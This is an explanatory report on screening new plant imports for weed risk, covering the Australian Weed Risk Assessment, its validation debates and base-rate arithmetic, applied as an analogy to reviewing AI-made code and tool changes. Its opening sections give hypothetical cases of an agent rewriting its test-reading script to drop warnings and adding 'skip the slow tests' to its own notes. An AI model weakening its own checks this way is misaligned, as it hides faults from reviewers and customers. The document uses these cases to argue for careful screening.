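# Screening AI-made changes for delayed and indirect harm, with lessons from invasive species risk assessment

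## What is screened before release, and how screening is scored

Screening means judging a candidate before release to accept it, reject it or ask for more evidence. Governments have screened imported plants and animals for decades because a small share of introduced species spread and do lasting damage. Software teams began doing similar work more recently. AI systems now write much of the world's new code, and some also alter their own tools, instructions or training, so someone has to decide which of these changes to accept before anyone knows their later effects.

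The Australian Department of Agriculture lets no new plant species into the country until assessors have judged whether it could become a weed. Part of their procedure is a scored questionnaire, the 49-question Weed Risk Assessment (WRA). Suppose a quarantine officer receives an application to import a new pasture grass that grows fast, survives drought and feeds cattle. Graziers want it for those qualities, but the same qualities could help it spread beyond the paddock. The officer would most like to know whether, forty years on, dry stands of this grass will feed fires in a woodland that now seldom burns, but examining the seed can't answer that.

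An engineer at a software company has a different kind of request to review. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and editing files as it goes) has rewritten the script it uses to read test results. The new version drops repeated warnings, so the agent has less to read and finishes sooner. Every existing test passes. If one of the dropped warnings ever matters, the agent will miss it, and customers will run into the fault months later in another program the agent worked on.

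Neither of them can observe the most important harm, because it comes later and indirectly. But the officer can check whether a grass has invaded other places, while a script the agent wrote this morning has no record to check. A US National Research Council committee concluded in *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) that a record of invading elsewhere is still the most reliable predictor that a plant will invade again.

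### From arrival to spread

An introduced species is one that people have moved outside its native range, on purpose or by accident. If it sustains itself in the wild without help, it is naturalised. Many introduced plants are instead what botanists call casuals, which flower and may occasionally seed but die out unless people keep bringing in more. An invasive species is a naturalised species that spreads widely. *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants* (Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues, 2000) gives rough thresholds for this spread. A plant that spreads by seed is invasive if it produces reproducing offspring more than 100 metres from the parents in under 50 years, and for one that spreads by roots or runners the threshold is more than 6 metres in three years.

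They defined their terms strictly because other papers used the same word to mean different things. Of the 157 papers on woody plants they reviewed, only 23 per cent used "naturalised" in the conventional sense of self-sustaining. Another 29 per cent used it to mean invasive, and 25 per cent to mean non-native. Anyone who pools lists based on such different definitions will miscalculate the share of species that become invasive, a figure that matters a great deal to screeners.

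"Invasive" has a worse ambiguity, because some definitions include harm and others don't. Richardson and colleagues wanted the word to describe spread alone. A 1999 US executive order applied it only to alien species that damage, or probably will damage, the economy, the environment or human health, and many laws and studies follow that usage. Richardson and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 80 per cent of invasive plants are harmful enough to count as weeds or pests, and that only about a tenth change whole ecosystems over large areas. The rest spread without any effect that people can detect in practice, as does *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the small cress that geneticists grow in laboratories.

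The usual account of how a species gets from its home range to a new one comes from Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* merges an older scheme for plants with one for animals, and divides the process into transport, introduction, establishment and spread, with barriers to cross at each stage. The pasture grass must first cross the sea, which it does in a shipping container, and then get past the fence of the field where the farmer sowed it. Outside the field, individual plants must survive and reproduce over enough generations for the population to sustain itself. The grass must then disperse and survive the conditions at each new site. Those conditions differ more from the ones at the starting point as the grass moves outward, so spreading amounts to establishing repeatedly in less familiar places. The international biodiversity panel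 IPBES gives the same stages and barriers in its glossary entry *invasion stages*.

Most species fail at some barrier. But one failure doesn't prove that a species will keep failing, because a later introduction to the same place can succeed, as happened with starlings in New York.

Harm has no fixed position in this sequence, and Blackburn and colleagues deliberately left it out. Harm usually grows as a species spreads, but a single fox had an impact on Garden Island in Western Australia even though there was no fox population there. Some widespread species are thought to be harmless, but Blackburn and colleagues suspect that in most of these cases nobody has looked hard enough for harm.

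### Changes that AI systems make

An AI-made change is code or a tool that an AI system produced, or an alteration it made to an AI system's instructions, memory, training data or weights. The most familiar kind is application code, such as a discount field that an agent adds to the checkout page of an online shop. Agents also write tools for their own use, like the script that shortens test results. An agent may edit its own instructions or memory, for instance by adding "skip the slow tests unless a user asks for them" to the notes it reads at the start of each session. It may also change a model's training data or weights. An agent that deletes "low-quality" examples from a training set alters the next model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves.

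A bad discount field hurts the shop, but a bad line in the notes file affects every later task for which the agent reads that file, including tasks nobody had thought of when the line was added. A reviewer who reads only the line will see what seems to be harmless advice about saving time.

Reviewers already face a very large volume of changes. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers of a shared codebase can accept or refuse, which makes it a fair counterpart to the import application. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40 per cent of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17 per cent in March. That came to 110 million in the month. The share can be higher still within AI companies. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over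 80 per cent of the code that entered the company's production codebase in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers were by then each producing about eight times as much code as before coding agents, though the company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The eightfold figure is still the relevant one for reviewers, because they have to check all the code however productive it is.

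AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In November, OpenAI published internal measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share its agents finished without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

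Much of the code that agents write gets no human review. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a commercial tracker, sampled 268 agent-written pull requests that projects had merged in late July and August 2026, excluding small personal projects. A person other than the author had reviewed 44 per cent of them. The sample is small and covers only public code, so the figure for all software could be quite different. Invasive species screening is also limited to the candidates submitted for it. Blackburn and colleagues point out that ships carry thousands of marine animals around the world every hour in their ballast water. Import screening misses these animals because no importer submits them for assessment.

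### Delayed harm and indirect harm

The grass and the script each caused harm that was both delayed and indirect, but the two are better considered separately. Delayed harm appears long after release. Indirect harm reaches its victim through a third party or a changed environment, and may do so immediately.

Harm from an introduced species can be delayed. Suppose a nursery imports a tree species that has separate male and female plants, and by chance every imported plant is male. The trees can grow in gardens for decades without producing seed. If somebody later brings in a female, the species can begin to spread. In Richardson and colleagues' definition, the 50-year period for such a species starts once both sexes have arrived, if it reproduces only by seed. The lag is the time between introduction or release and the start of rapid spread or visible harm, and ecologists have records with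 dates that show how long it can last.

Software has a well-known case of delayed harm. Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format that will overflow on 19 January 2038. If an agent copies this format into a new program today, the program will give correct results until that date, unless it has to handle later dates before then, as a program for thirty-year mortgages would.

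Indirect harm in ecology often occurs through fire, water or soil. Molasses grass, *Melinis minutiflora*, is an African pasture grass that Richardson and colleagues list among the invaders that promote fire. A native tree may compete successfully with the grass for light and water and still die in a fire that the grass helped spread. An assessor who tested only whether the grass outcompetes tree seedlings would miss this harm.

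Engineers see the same problem when programs share a resource. For example, an agent changes a shopping app to retry failed requests after one second instead of thirty. The app becomes more reliable, as its own tests show. But when many requests fail at once, a million phones retry every second. This slows the shared database so much that another department's payroll system stops, even though nobody changed that system.

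Delayed and indirect harm need different remedies. Monitoring for longer can catch delayed harm if the trigger occurs during that time. It won't catch indirect harm to the payroll system if people monitor only the app.

### The four outcomes of a screen

To evaluate a screen, a tester runs it on candidates already known to be harmful or harmless and sorts the results into a two-by-two table.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
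|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the screen** | correct alarm (a) | false alarm (b) |
| **Passed by the screen** | miss (c) | correct pass (d) |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful candidates the screen flags, or a ÷ (a + c). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless candidates it flags, or b ÷ (b + d). Both matter because an officer who refused every plant would have perfect sensitivity but also keep out every useful crop.

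The base rate is the share of all candidates that are harmful, (a + c) ÷ total. Predictive value is the probability that a flagged candidate is harmful, a ÷ (a + b). People easily confuse it with sensitivity because both have the correct alarms, a, as the numerator. Sensitivity is the share of harmful grasses that the screen caught, which is useful for testing the screen. An officer reviewing a flagged application needs the predictive value. It depends on the base rate as well as the screen, and harmful species are rare among those that people introduce.

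Filling in the table takes judgement. When the screener asks for more evidence instead of giving a yes or no, the tester must either put the candidate in one of the rows or leave it out, and that choice changes the screen's figures. The columns depend on what the tester means by harm. If "truly harmful" means "invasive" in the sense of spread alone, then on Richardson and colleagues' estimate between a fifth and a half of the invasive plants in that column do no detectable damage.

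The column a species belongs in also depends on when the test is done. The National Research Council's committee noted that some plants with bad records abroad have entered the United States repeatedly without becoming a problem, but could still become invasive there if chance later favored them. A tester today would count such a plant as harmless and a flag on it as a false alarm, though in thirty years the same flag might prove correct.

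A good score is of little use if only one skilled assessor can achieve it. The committee held that a sound predictive system must be open to review, use independent factors that matter in the invasion process, and produce the same outcome whoever applies it. Expert judgement can fail the last requirement because two experts may read the same file and disagree about the threat.

Screening itself creates a further gap, because nobody finds out how a refused grass would have behaved in the country, and a pull request that a reviewer turns down never runs for any customer. The decisions of a screen in use therefore can't supply the outcomes for its top row, which covers the refused cases. Ecologists got around this by scoring plants that had entered long before anyone screened them as if they were new, since their behaviour was already on record.

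## Scoring systems tested on past introductions

Many of these tests used Australia's WRA or a local version of it. Paul Pheloung developed the system while working for the Western Australian Department of Agriculture, and federal assessors have applied it to new plants since 1997. Before then, officers checked each proposed import against a list of prohibited species, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment system*. The list kept out known weeds, but officers had no way to judge unlisted plants.

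### How the points add up

An assessor reads the published literature on the plant, which should take a day or less, and then answers up to 49 questions. Some concern its history and geography: whether people have domesticated it, which climates suit it, and whether it has become a weed elsewhere. Others concern undesirable traits, such as spines, toxicity or a tendency to feed fires. The rest concern its biology, including how it reproduces, how its seeds travel and how well it survives cutting or burning.

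On most questions, a yes typically scores one point, a no minus one and an unknown zero, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*. For a few questions, the points depend on the answer to another question. The assessor may leave some questions blank as long as a minimum number are answered. The department accepts a plant that scores below 1 and refuses one that scores above 6. A plant that scores from 1 to 6 stays out until somebody has evaluated it further, which can mean growing it in an experiment.

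Thatch grass, *Hyparrhenia rufa*, is much like the pasture grass in the quarantine officer's application. It is a tall African perennial that people have carried to tropical regions around the world, mainly to feed cattle. UF/IFAS's *Hyparrhenia rufa* (2017), the University of Florida's assessment of the grass, uses the Australian questions with the climate section rewritten for Florida.

| Group of questions | Points | Where the points come from |
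|---|---|---|
| Domestication | 0 | Farmers grow it, but there is no sign that anyone has bred it to be less weedy |
| Climate and distribution | 2 | It tolerates a wide range of climates and rainfall |
| Record elsewhere | 10 | Naturalised abroad (2), weed of disturbed ground (2), environmental weed (4), weedy relatives (2) |
| Undesirable traits | 2 | Fire hazard, growth on poor soil and dense stands add 3; cattle eat it, which subtracts 1 |
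| Plant type | 1 | It is a grass |
| Reproduction | 1 | Viable seed, no need for a partner and breeding within a year add 3; two unknowns subtract 2 |
| Dispersal | 0 | Vehicles, people, wind and animal fur add 4; four other routes, with no evidence for any, subtract 4 |
| Persistence | 0 | Tolerance of burning and grazing, and doubt about herbicides, add 2; two unknowns about its seeds subtract 2 |
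| **Total** | **16** | High risk |

Ten of the sixteen points come from the plant's record elsewhere. Florida's climate suits the grass, which adds no points directly but increases the weight given to that record. Without the ten points, the grass would score 6, and the recommendation would change from refusal to further evaluation. Two of the remaining points, for fire and for dense stands, also depend on what people saw in places the grass had already invaded, so an assessor scoring it before it spread beyond Africa might have given it only 4.

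In Queensland, thatch grass takes over the ground beneath open woodland and adds fuel, so fires become more frequent and more intense, and the grass replaces the native plants that burn. This is the indirect harm that the quarantine officer most wanted to foresee, but the question about fire is worth only one point, the same as the question about being a grass. Most of the weight for this kind of damage comes from the four points for being an environmental weed, which an assessor can award only after somebody has observed the damage. Adding up points also treats each trait separately. Cattle like thatch grass, which lowers its score, but that is also why people planted it so widely in places where it could burn.

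The Florida assessors scored most unknown answers about reproduction, dispersal and persistence as if the answer were no. If they had scored them as zero, as is typical in Australia, the grass would have reached 22. The choice made no difference to the recommendation for such a well-studied weed, but it easily could for an obscure plant with a middling score.

### Calibration and later tests

Pheloung had scientists score 370 species in this way to set the cut-offs, judging Australia's own weeds only on their record abroad. In a separate survey, scientists who knew the species classed 139 as serious weeds, 147 as minor weeds and 84 as non-weeds.

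The scores of serious weeds and non-weeds overlapped, so no pair of cut-offs could separate them completely. With the cut-offs Pheloung chose, assessors would have accepted none of the serious weeds and 16 per cent of the minor ones, and refused 7 per cent of the non-weeds. Of all the species, 29 per cent would have needed further evaluation. Refusing plants at a score of 6 instead of 7 would have reduced the share needing further evaluation to 22 per cent, but raised the share of non-weeds refused from 7 to 15 per cent, including some useful plants.

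These are good results, but Pheloung chose the cut-offs after seeing how the same 370 species scored, so they are weak evidence of how well the system would classify other species. Tests on other plants in other countries are better evidence, and researchers have run them in places including Hawaii, Canada, the Czech Republic and Tanzania.

Doria Gordon, an ecologist who tested the system in Florida, compared the results then available from temperate and tropical regions, islands and continents. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon 2008) reported that, on average, the WRA correctly rejected 90 per cent of major invaders and correctly accepted 70 per cent of non-invaders. The Department of Agriculture cites the same averages in support of its system.

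If only outright refusals count as flags, the system's sensitivity is 90 per cent. Its false-alarm rate is less certain, because the averages don't separate the other 30 per cent of non-invaders into plants that assessors would have refused and plants that they would have held for further evaluation. Counting only refusals, the rate is at most 30 per cent and may be much lower, since Pheloung's calibration gave 7 per cent. A refusal keeps a harmless shrub out of gardens permanently, whereas further evaluation means a delay and perhaps a field trial. The difference hardly matters to an Australian importer who can't afford a trial, though, because a plant held for evaluation stays out too.

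Researchers have tried to shrink this middle group with a short second set of questions. In Gordon's figures, the second screen cut the share of species needing further evaluation from 27 to 10 per cent. This avoids a lot of waiting, but it only helps if the second screen's decisions are about as accurate as the first's.

The system's results in daily use look less favourable to importers. *Use of the weed risk assessment tool in Australia's approach* reports that assessors dealt with close to 1,000 proposals between 1997 and 2003. They refused 30 per cent, allowed 46 per cent and could not decide on 23 per cent, so more than half of the plants stayed out, at least for a time. The share of refused plants that would have become weeds depends on the base rate and is probably far lower than a sensitivity of 90 per cent suggests.

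### Crops that score like weeds

The US Department of Agriculture's inspection agency, USDA APHIS, developed its own tool from the Australian one. Assessors give a plant one score for its ability to establish and spread and another for its impact. Logistic regression, a statistical model that turns scores into probabilities, then places the plant in one of three classes: low risk, evaluate further or high risk. Assessors also rate how uncertain each answer is, and a computer reruns the scoring many times with varied answers to show how much the result could change. Plants classed as "evaluate further" automatically go through a second screen.

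In *Predicting Biofuel Invasiveness*, Smith, Tekiela and Barney ran both tools on 40 species connected to farming. Ten were introduced for agriculture and later became invasive, 14 were ordinary crops, and 16 were candidates for biofuel. The researchers expected the invasive plants to score high, the ordinary crops low, and the biofuel candidates in between.

Both tools flagged all ten invaders. But the Australian tool also rejected nine of the 14 crops, including wheat, rice, barley and potatoes. It accepted only maize, cotton and soybeans. The American tool did better but still rated five crops as high risk. It ranked cereal rye between cogongrass and kudzu, a vine that has overrun large areas of the south-eastern United States. The Australian tool rejected every fuel plant except a sterile form of giant miscanthus, a tall grass, which it held for further evaluation.

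Nine out of 14 is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate for plants in general, because the researchers deliberately chose a difficult group. Farmers want plants that establish easily and grow fast in many climates, and weeds share these traits. But these are also the plants that importers have most reason to propose. A screen can have a low average false-alarm rate across all non-invaders and still perform badly on the plants importers most want.

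Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a species can include both a crop and a weed. Grain sorghum and shattercane, a weed of grain fields, belong to the same species, so evidence about shattercane counted against sorghum. When the researchers scored the sterile and fertile forms of giant miscanthus separately, the sterile form scored as safer on both tools. Scoring every variety separately would avoid this problem, but there are too many varieties for this to be practical, and scientists have studied few of them closely.

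Their other explanation is that scientists know a lot about crops, including when crops have escaped and become weeds, while hardly anyone has measured the impact of many invasive plants. A plant can therefore score higher because people have studied it more carefully. It's also likely that a dangerous plant may score low because nobody has studied it, which is worse for a screener.

Assessors can also disagree about a well-known plant. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work by Roger Cousens in which scores for canola ranged from 1 to 19. On the Australian scale, a score of 1 leads to a request for more evidence and a score of 19 to refusal. A fixed list of questions therefore doesn't guarantee the consistency that the National Research Council's committee wanted. The Australian department's written guidelines for interpreting the questions may narrow the range.

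### Candidates with no record

Thatch grass got most of its points from its behaviour abroad, and the calibration suggests that this is common. Across the 370 species, the climate and history score had a correlation of 0.62 with how weedy the plant was in Australia. The correlation was 0.50 for the biological questions and 0.44 for the undesirable traits. It was 0.69 for all the questions together, so the questions about biology and traits added only a little once the assessor knew the plant's climate and history.

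A much shorter questionnaire might be enough. In *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*, Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009) fitted a decision tree, a series of branching questions, to Australia's actual assessments. A tree using only five of the 35 variables they started with gave the same outcome as the full system for 71 per cent of species. The five were accidental spread by people, weedy relatives, a record as a weed elsewhere, reproduction from pieces of the plant, and tolerance of cutting, cultivation or fire.

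The tree's 71 per cent agreement with the full system is well above the 46 per cent that someone would have reached by guessing "accept" for every decision Pheloung counted up to 2003. But the tree still disagrees with the full system on more than a quarter of species. Weber and colleagues' comparison measures how often the two agree, not how often either is right, so a quarantine officer can't use it to decide between them when they disagree.

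The tree's first split did not use a species' record as a weed elsewhere. Weber and colleagues take this as a sign that the WRA can catch species with no history of weediness. It is some evidence for that, but one of the other four variables, weedy relatives, is also a record of weediness, though in related plants. Weber and colleagues then removed the variables that depend on people. The new tree used four variables: suitability for a broad range of climates, reproduction within a year, self-fertilisation and, as before, tolerance of cutting, cultivation or fire. It matched the full system for 65 per cent of species.

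These traits may not catch 65 per cent of future weeds, even though a botanist could judge all four in the home range of a plant nobody has ever moved. The tree was reproducing decisions by assessors who also knew whatever record each plant had. Plants with weedy traits will often have a bad record too, so the traits may have predicted the decisions partly for that reason.

A plant may also have an empty record either because people have planted it in thirty countries without it ever escaping, which is good evidence that it is safe, or because nobody has taken it anywhere. One of the WRA's questions, about whether people have repeatedly introduced the plant outside its natural range, helps an assessor tell these cases apart. If the plant has never been introduced elsewhere, the assessor can judge it only by its traits and its relatives, and a total between 1 and 6 would not be surprising.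 With a total in that range, the decision has to wait until someone collects new evidence.

A script that an agent rewrote this morning has no track record, like a plant that has never been introduced outside its native range. An engineer can still check related changes, such as earlier ones that the same model made to the same kind of program. But thatch grass got only two of its sixteen points for having weedy relatives, and reviewers would need to find out how similar the harms from related changes are before giving that record much weight.

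### Lonsdale's objections and the replies

Researchers who tested screens based mostly on the plant itself reported success rates of around 90 per cent. These figures puzzled Mark Lonsdale, an ecologist at Australia's national science agency, because whether an introduced plant becomes invasive depends on its genes, on the place it reaches and on chance, including how many seeds arrive and how often. Another prominent ecologist, Michael Crawley, had called attempts to predict the outcome futile. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, suggested that the tests were not rigorous enough. He drew on medicine, where researchers have long had to work out whether a test for a disease is as good as it seems.

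His complaint about the choice of species is probably the most serious. Researchers often build a screen from one collection of plants and then test it on others from the same collection, with far more extreme weeds and obviously harmless plants than a border officer would meet. Almost any questionnaire would pass a test made up of kudzu, cogongrass and a few delicate orchids, but the result wouldn't show how well it classifies an ordinary garden shrub. More than three-quarters of Pheloung's 370 species were weeds of some kind. A large share of weeds doesn't in itself raise sensitivity, but choosing notorious ones does, because they are easier to detect.

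The assessors may also already know whether a plant became a weed. Someone who has watched thatch grass burn through a woodland will probably be quicker to agree that it "forms dense thickets" than someone who has never heard of it. Medical researchers guard against this bias by not telling the person who reads the test which patients are ill. Pheloung told his assessors to ignore what the plants had done in Australia, but experts can't forget what they know just because they are told to. The problem is worse if the person who scores the plant also decides whether it counts as a weed, since that decision involves a value judgement.

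Accuracy figures can also leave out little-known species. Suppose a researcher starts with 100 plants, can't find enough information on 20 of them, and reports accuracy for the other 80. The missing 20 might be shrubs from remote mountains that botanists have described once and never studied again, which are the plants an officer needs help with. The WRA has less of this problem than some tools because assessors can leave questions unanswered, but Pheloung's 370 species still included only those that at least two of his surveyed scientists knew well enough to classify.

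Lonsdale's next objection is about when and where people measured the traits. A shrub may set few seeds at home because insects eat most of its flowers, then set thousands in a new country where those insects don't live. If a tester uses the seed count from the new country, the shrub scores as a prolific seeder and the screen "predicts" the invasion. An officer assessing the shrub before it was first introduced would have only the lower count. The points thatch grass scored for fire and dense stands have the same weakness. This objection most weakens the claim that traits alone can identify a weed with no record of invasion, because the traits may have been measured where the plant had already invaded.

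A subtler problem is that related species are not independent tests of a screen. If a screen catches all ten African pasture grasses in a test, the result may be closer to one success counted ten times, because the grasses inherited many of their traits from common ancestors. The measured success rate might still be correct, but researchers should be much less sure of it than if the species were unrelated. Lonsdale also lists late-spreading plants and the low base rate of weeds as problems.

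The most direct reply from the system's supporters is *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* (2010), by Onderdonk, Gordon and colleagues, who had tested the system in Florida. They agreed that the regional tests differed in important ways, including the share of weeds among the species and the evidence an assessor needed before answering a question. But when they varied such choices using their Florida data, they found overall accuracy "relatively insensitive" to the changes they tried. They still wanted assessors to apply the system more consistently and to show more clearly how they reached their answers.

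This is good evidence against the suspicion that one team's choices produced the high figures. It doesn't settle the objections that assessors already knew the answer or that traits were measured after invasion. If those flaws affect every version of a test, the results will agree and still be too high. The tests in other countries show that cut-offs chosen for Australian plants work elsewhere, which answers part of Lonsdale's first complaint. They have a similar weakness, though, because a weed notorious enough to be in Pheloung's collection may well be on another country's list too.

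The Department of Agriculture also relies on practical results. A government review after seven years found the system generally robust and effective, and a 2007 economic study by Reuben Keller and colleagues found that it brought Australia a considerable net benefit within a decade. A screen that is less than 90 per cent accurate can still be worth having if the weeds it stops would have cost enough. Smith and colleagues object that the economic study left out commercial species. That omission matters because the Australian tool rejected many crops in their own test.

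Lonsdale described a better test. Researchers would start with a large group of species that had entered a country, establish which had become weeds, and draw random samples of weeds and non-weeds. Different people would then score the plants, using a screen built from a separate set of species. To match the officer's situation, the scorers would also need to work from descriptions of each plant in its native range, written before anyone had seen what it did abroad.

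## Base rates, probability and the cost of errors

Australian assessors would refuse a pasture grass that scores 16 on the WRA, but the score doesn't give the probability that the grass would become a weed. To estimate that probability, they also need the base rate of weeds among all proposed plants. Ecologists' estimates of such rates for many groups of species range from one in a thousand to about one in two.

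### The tens rule and later counts

The best-known estimate is the tens rule, which the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in *The varying success of invaders* (1996). They treated an invasion as a series of steps and estimated that about one species in ten gets through each. Carey Smith's thesis on the Australian system, *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (1999), lists three steps for an imported species: getting into the wild, breeding successfully there, and becoming a pest that costs people money. If one in ten gets through each step, one imported species in a thousand becomes a pest.

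The rule is less precise than it sounds, because "one in ten" means anything from 5 to 20 per cent. Over three steps, the predicted share of species that become pests therefore ranges from one in 8,000 to one in 125. The prediction also depends on where the count starts. For species already in the wild, only two steps remain, so the rule predicts that one in a hundred will become a pest.

Australia's plant counts allow a rough check of the rule. The Department of Agriculture's *Reasons for the Weed Risk Assessment system* gives close to 29,000 introduced plant species, of which about 3,300 have naturalised. State and territory laws list about 500 of these as noxious weeds. So about 11 per cent of the introduced species have naturalised, and about 15 per cent of the naturalised ones are noxious, both near one in ten. But noxious weeds make up 1.7 per cent of all introduced species, which is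 more than the rule predicts. Most of the 29,000 have probably never left gardens and fields, so they should be counted from import, and for plants counted that way the rule predicts 0.1 per cent, or 0.8 per cent at most.

These counts also change with time and with the definition of harm. In 1999, Carey Smith reported 2,200 naturalised species, about 220 of them noxious, and cited an estimate that 0.23 per cent of imported species become weeds. The number of noxious species has more than doubled since then, partly because governments listed more of them and perhaps partly because more plants spread. Half of the 2,200 were on some kind of weed list, so counting every listed plant as harmful would have given five times as many harmful species as counting only the noxious ones. The total number of introductions is also uncertain, because nobody kept a reliable record after the first 20 years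 of European settlement.

The tens rule fits vertebrates badly. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that 79 per cent of introduced mammals and 50 per cent of introduced birds established themselves. Among those that established, 63 per cent of mammals and 34 per cent of birds became invasive. Multiplying these averages gives an overall invasion rate of roughly half for introduced mammals and 17 per cent for introduced birds. Jeschke had no worldwide data on how many animals people released or how often, so these rates may partly reflect how hard people tried to establish them. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, a literature review of six leading ideas about invasions, also placed the tens rule among the less well supported.

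Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) carried out the most thorough test for plants in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*. They compiled 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones worldwide, using "invasive" for established plants that do harm. In places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species, between 7.2 and 33.8 per cent of the established plants were invasive. The average was 17 per cent for countries and 25 per cent for continents. The continental figure is probably higher in part because a plant that does harm in one country counts as invasive for the whole continent. Islands had higher rates than mainlands, a difference that Jeschke did not find for birds and mammals. Tropical regions also had higher rates, although ecologists had often thought them resistant to invasion.

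Those percentages are shares of established plants, so they overstate the risk from a plant still at the border. If 11 per cent of introduced plants naturalise, as in Australia, and 17 per cent of those do harm, about 1.9 per cent of introduced plants do harm.

That average covers everything from orchids to fodder grasses, and the rate can be much higher for the plants in a particular trade. Lonsdale's 1994 study looked at 463 grasses and legumes introduced to northern Australia as tropical pasture. Carey Smith reports that 13 per cent became weeds. About a third of these were weeds of crops, a third were weeds of conservation areas, and a third were both. The 13 per cent rate is nearly eight times Australia's 1.7 per cent for all introduced plants, although Lonsdale's definition of a weed was broader than the legal one.

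Ninety-six per cent of the pasture plants were of no use, and less than 1 per cent were useful without causing weed problems. At least three-quarters of the useful plants were therefore also weeds. An officer who had refused one of the pasture plants at random would probably not have deprived graziers of a useful plant.

### From a warning to a probability

Suppose importers propose 10,000 plants and 2 per cent of them would become weeds, which is close to the Australian figure for noxious weeds. Suppose also that the screen flags 90 per cent of the weeds, the WRA's average for major invaders, and 10 per cent of the harmless plants.

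| | Would become weeds | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| **Passed** | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 flagged plants, 180 are weeds, so the predictive value is about 16 per cent. An officer who refuses every flagged plant will be wrong more than five times out of six, even though the screen correctly classifies 90 per cent of weeds and 90 per cent of harmless plants. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 49 times as many harmless plants as weeds.

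Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any screen. Call the base rate *r*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*. The probability that a plant is a weed and the screen flags it is *s* × *r*. The probability that it is harmless and the screen flags it anyway is *f* × (1 − *r*). The predictive value is the share of all flagged plants that are weeds:

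predictive value = (*s* × *r*) ÷ (*s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

With the figures above, that is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or 0.155.

Odds make it easier to see what a flag adds. Before screening, the odds that a plant is a weed are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies the odds by *s* ÷ *f*, which is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The odds become 9 to 49, which is again a probability of about 16 per cent. The flag is informative, since it makes the plant about eight times as likely to be a weed, but the starting probability was only 2 per cent.

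If the screen instead flags 30 per cent of harmless plants, a warning multiplies the odds that a plant is a weed by only 3. The same 180 true alarms then come with 2,940 false ones, and the predictive value falls to about 6 per cent. An Australian importer who can't afford a trial faces roughly this false-alarm rate, because the WRA accepts only about 70 per cent of non-invaders outright. When weeds are rare, reducing false alarms improves the predictive value more than catching the last few weeds does. In the original example, raising sensitivity from 90 to 100 per cent would lift the predictive value only from 16 to 17 per cent, while halving the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent would lift it to 27 per cent.

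The screen looks much better when judged by the plants it admits. Without screening, 200 of the 10,000 plants, or 2 per cent, would have become weeds. With screening, the country admits 8,840 plants, of which 20, or 0.23 per cent, become weeds. That is about one-ninth of the unscreened share. Even with a 30 per cent false-alarm rate, only 0.29 per cent of the admitted plants become weeds. A screen with a low predictive value can therefore keep out most weeds, as long as people are willing to do without many harmless plants.

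Lonsdale thought this effect could explain much of the disagreement between supporters of screening, who reported about 90 per cent accuracy, and Crawley, who called prediction futile. The supporters were describing how well a screen sorts plants with known outcomes. Crawley's pessimism makes sense for an officer judging a single flagged plant, which will probably turn out to be harmless. A reviewer looking for faults in agent-written code also has to account for how rare those faults are.

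### When nobody knows the base rate

The worked example assumes a base rate of 2 per cent, but published estimates differ more than a hundredfold. The table below varies the base rate and keeps sensitivity at 90 per cent.

| Base rate | Predictive value, 10% false alarms | Predictive value, 30% false alarms | Weeds among passed plants, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (tens rule, from import) | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
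| 0.23% (older Australian estimate) | 2% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 2% (worked example) | 16% | 6% | 0.23% |
| 13% (tropical pasture plants) | 57% | 31% | 1.6% |

At the lower false-alarm rate, more than half of the screen's warnings about tropical pasture plants would be correct. If the tens rule were right for imports, a screen with the same accuracy would be correct in fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings.

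In *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness* (2006), Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung converted each WRA score into a probability that the plant would become a weed. They corrected for the surplus of weeds among Pheloung's 370 species by combining Bayes' theorem with bootstrapping (drawing many random samples from the same data to see how much the results vary). They also allowed for uncertainty about the base rate. The probabilities were highly sensitive to the base rate, so an officer who is unsure of it must also be unsure what a score means.

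This uncertainty matters more for a long series of decisions than for a single one. Suppose an officer thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 0.2 per cent or 10 per cent. For a single flagged plant, the officer can use the average, 5.1 per cent, which gives a predictive value of about 33 per cent. But if a department refuses a thousand flagged plants on that basis, the share that would have become weeds will be about half if the true base rate is 10 per cent, or less than 2 per cent if it is 0.2 per cent, rather than a third. Records of past imports would narrow the range, and Carey Smith listed collecting them as a research priority.

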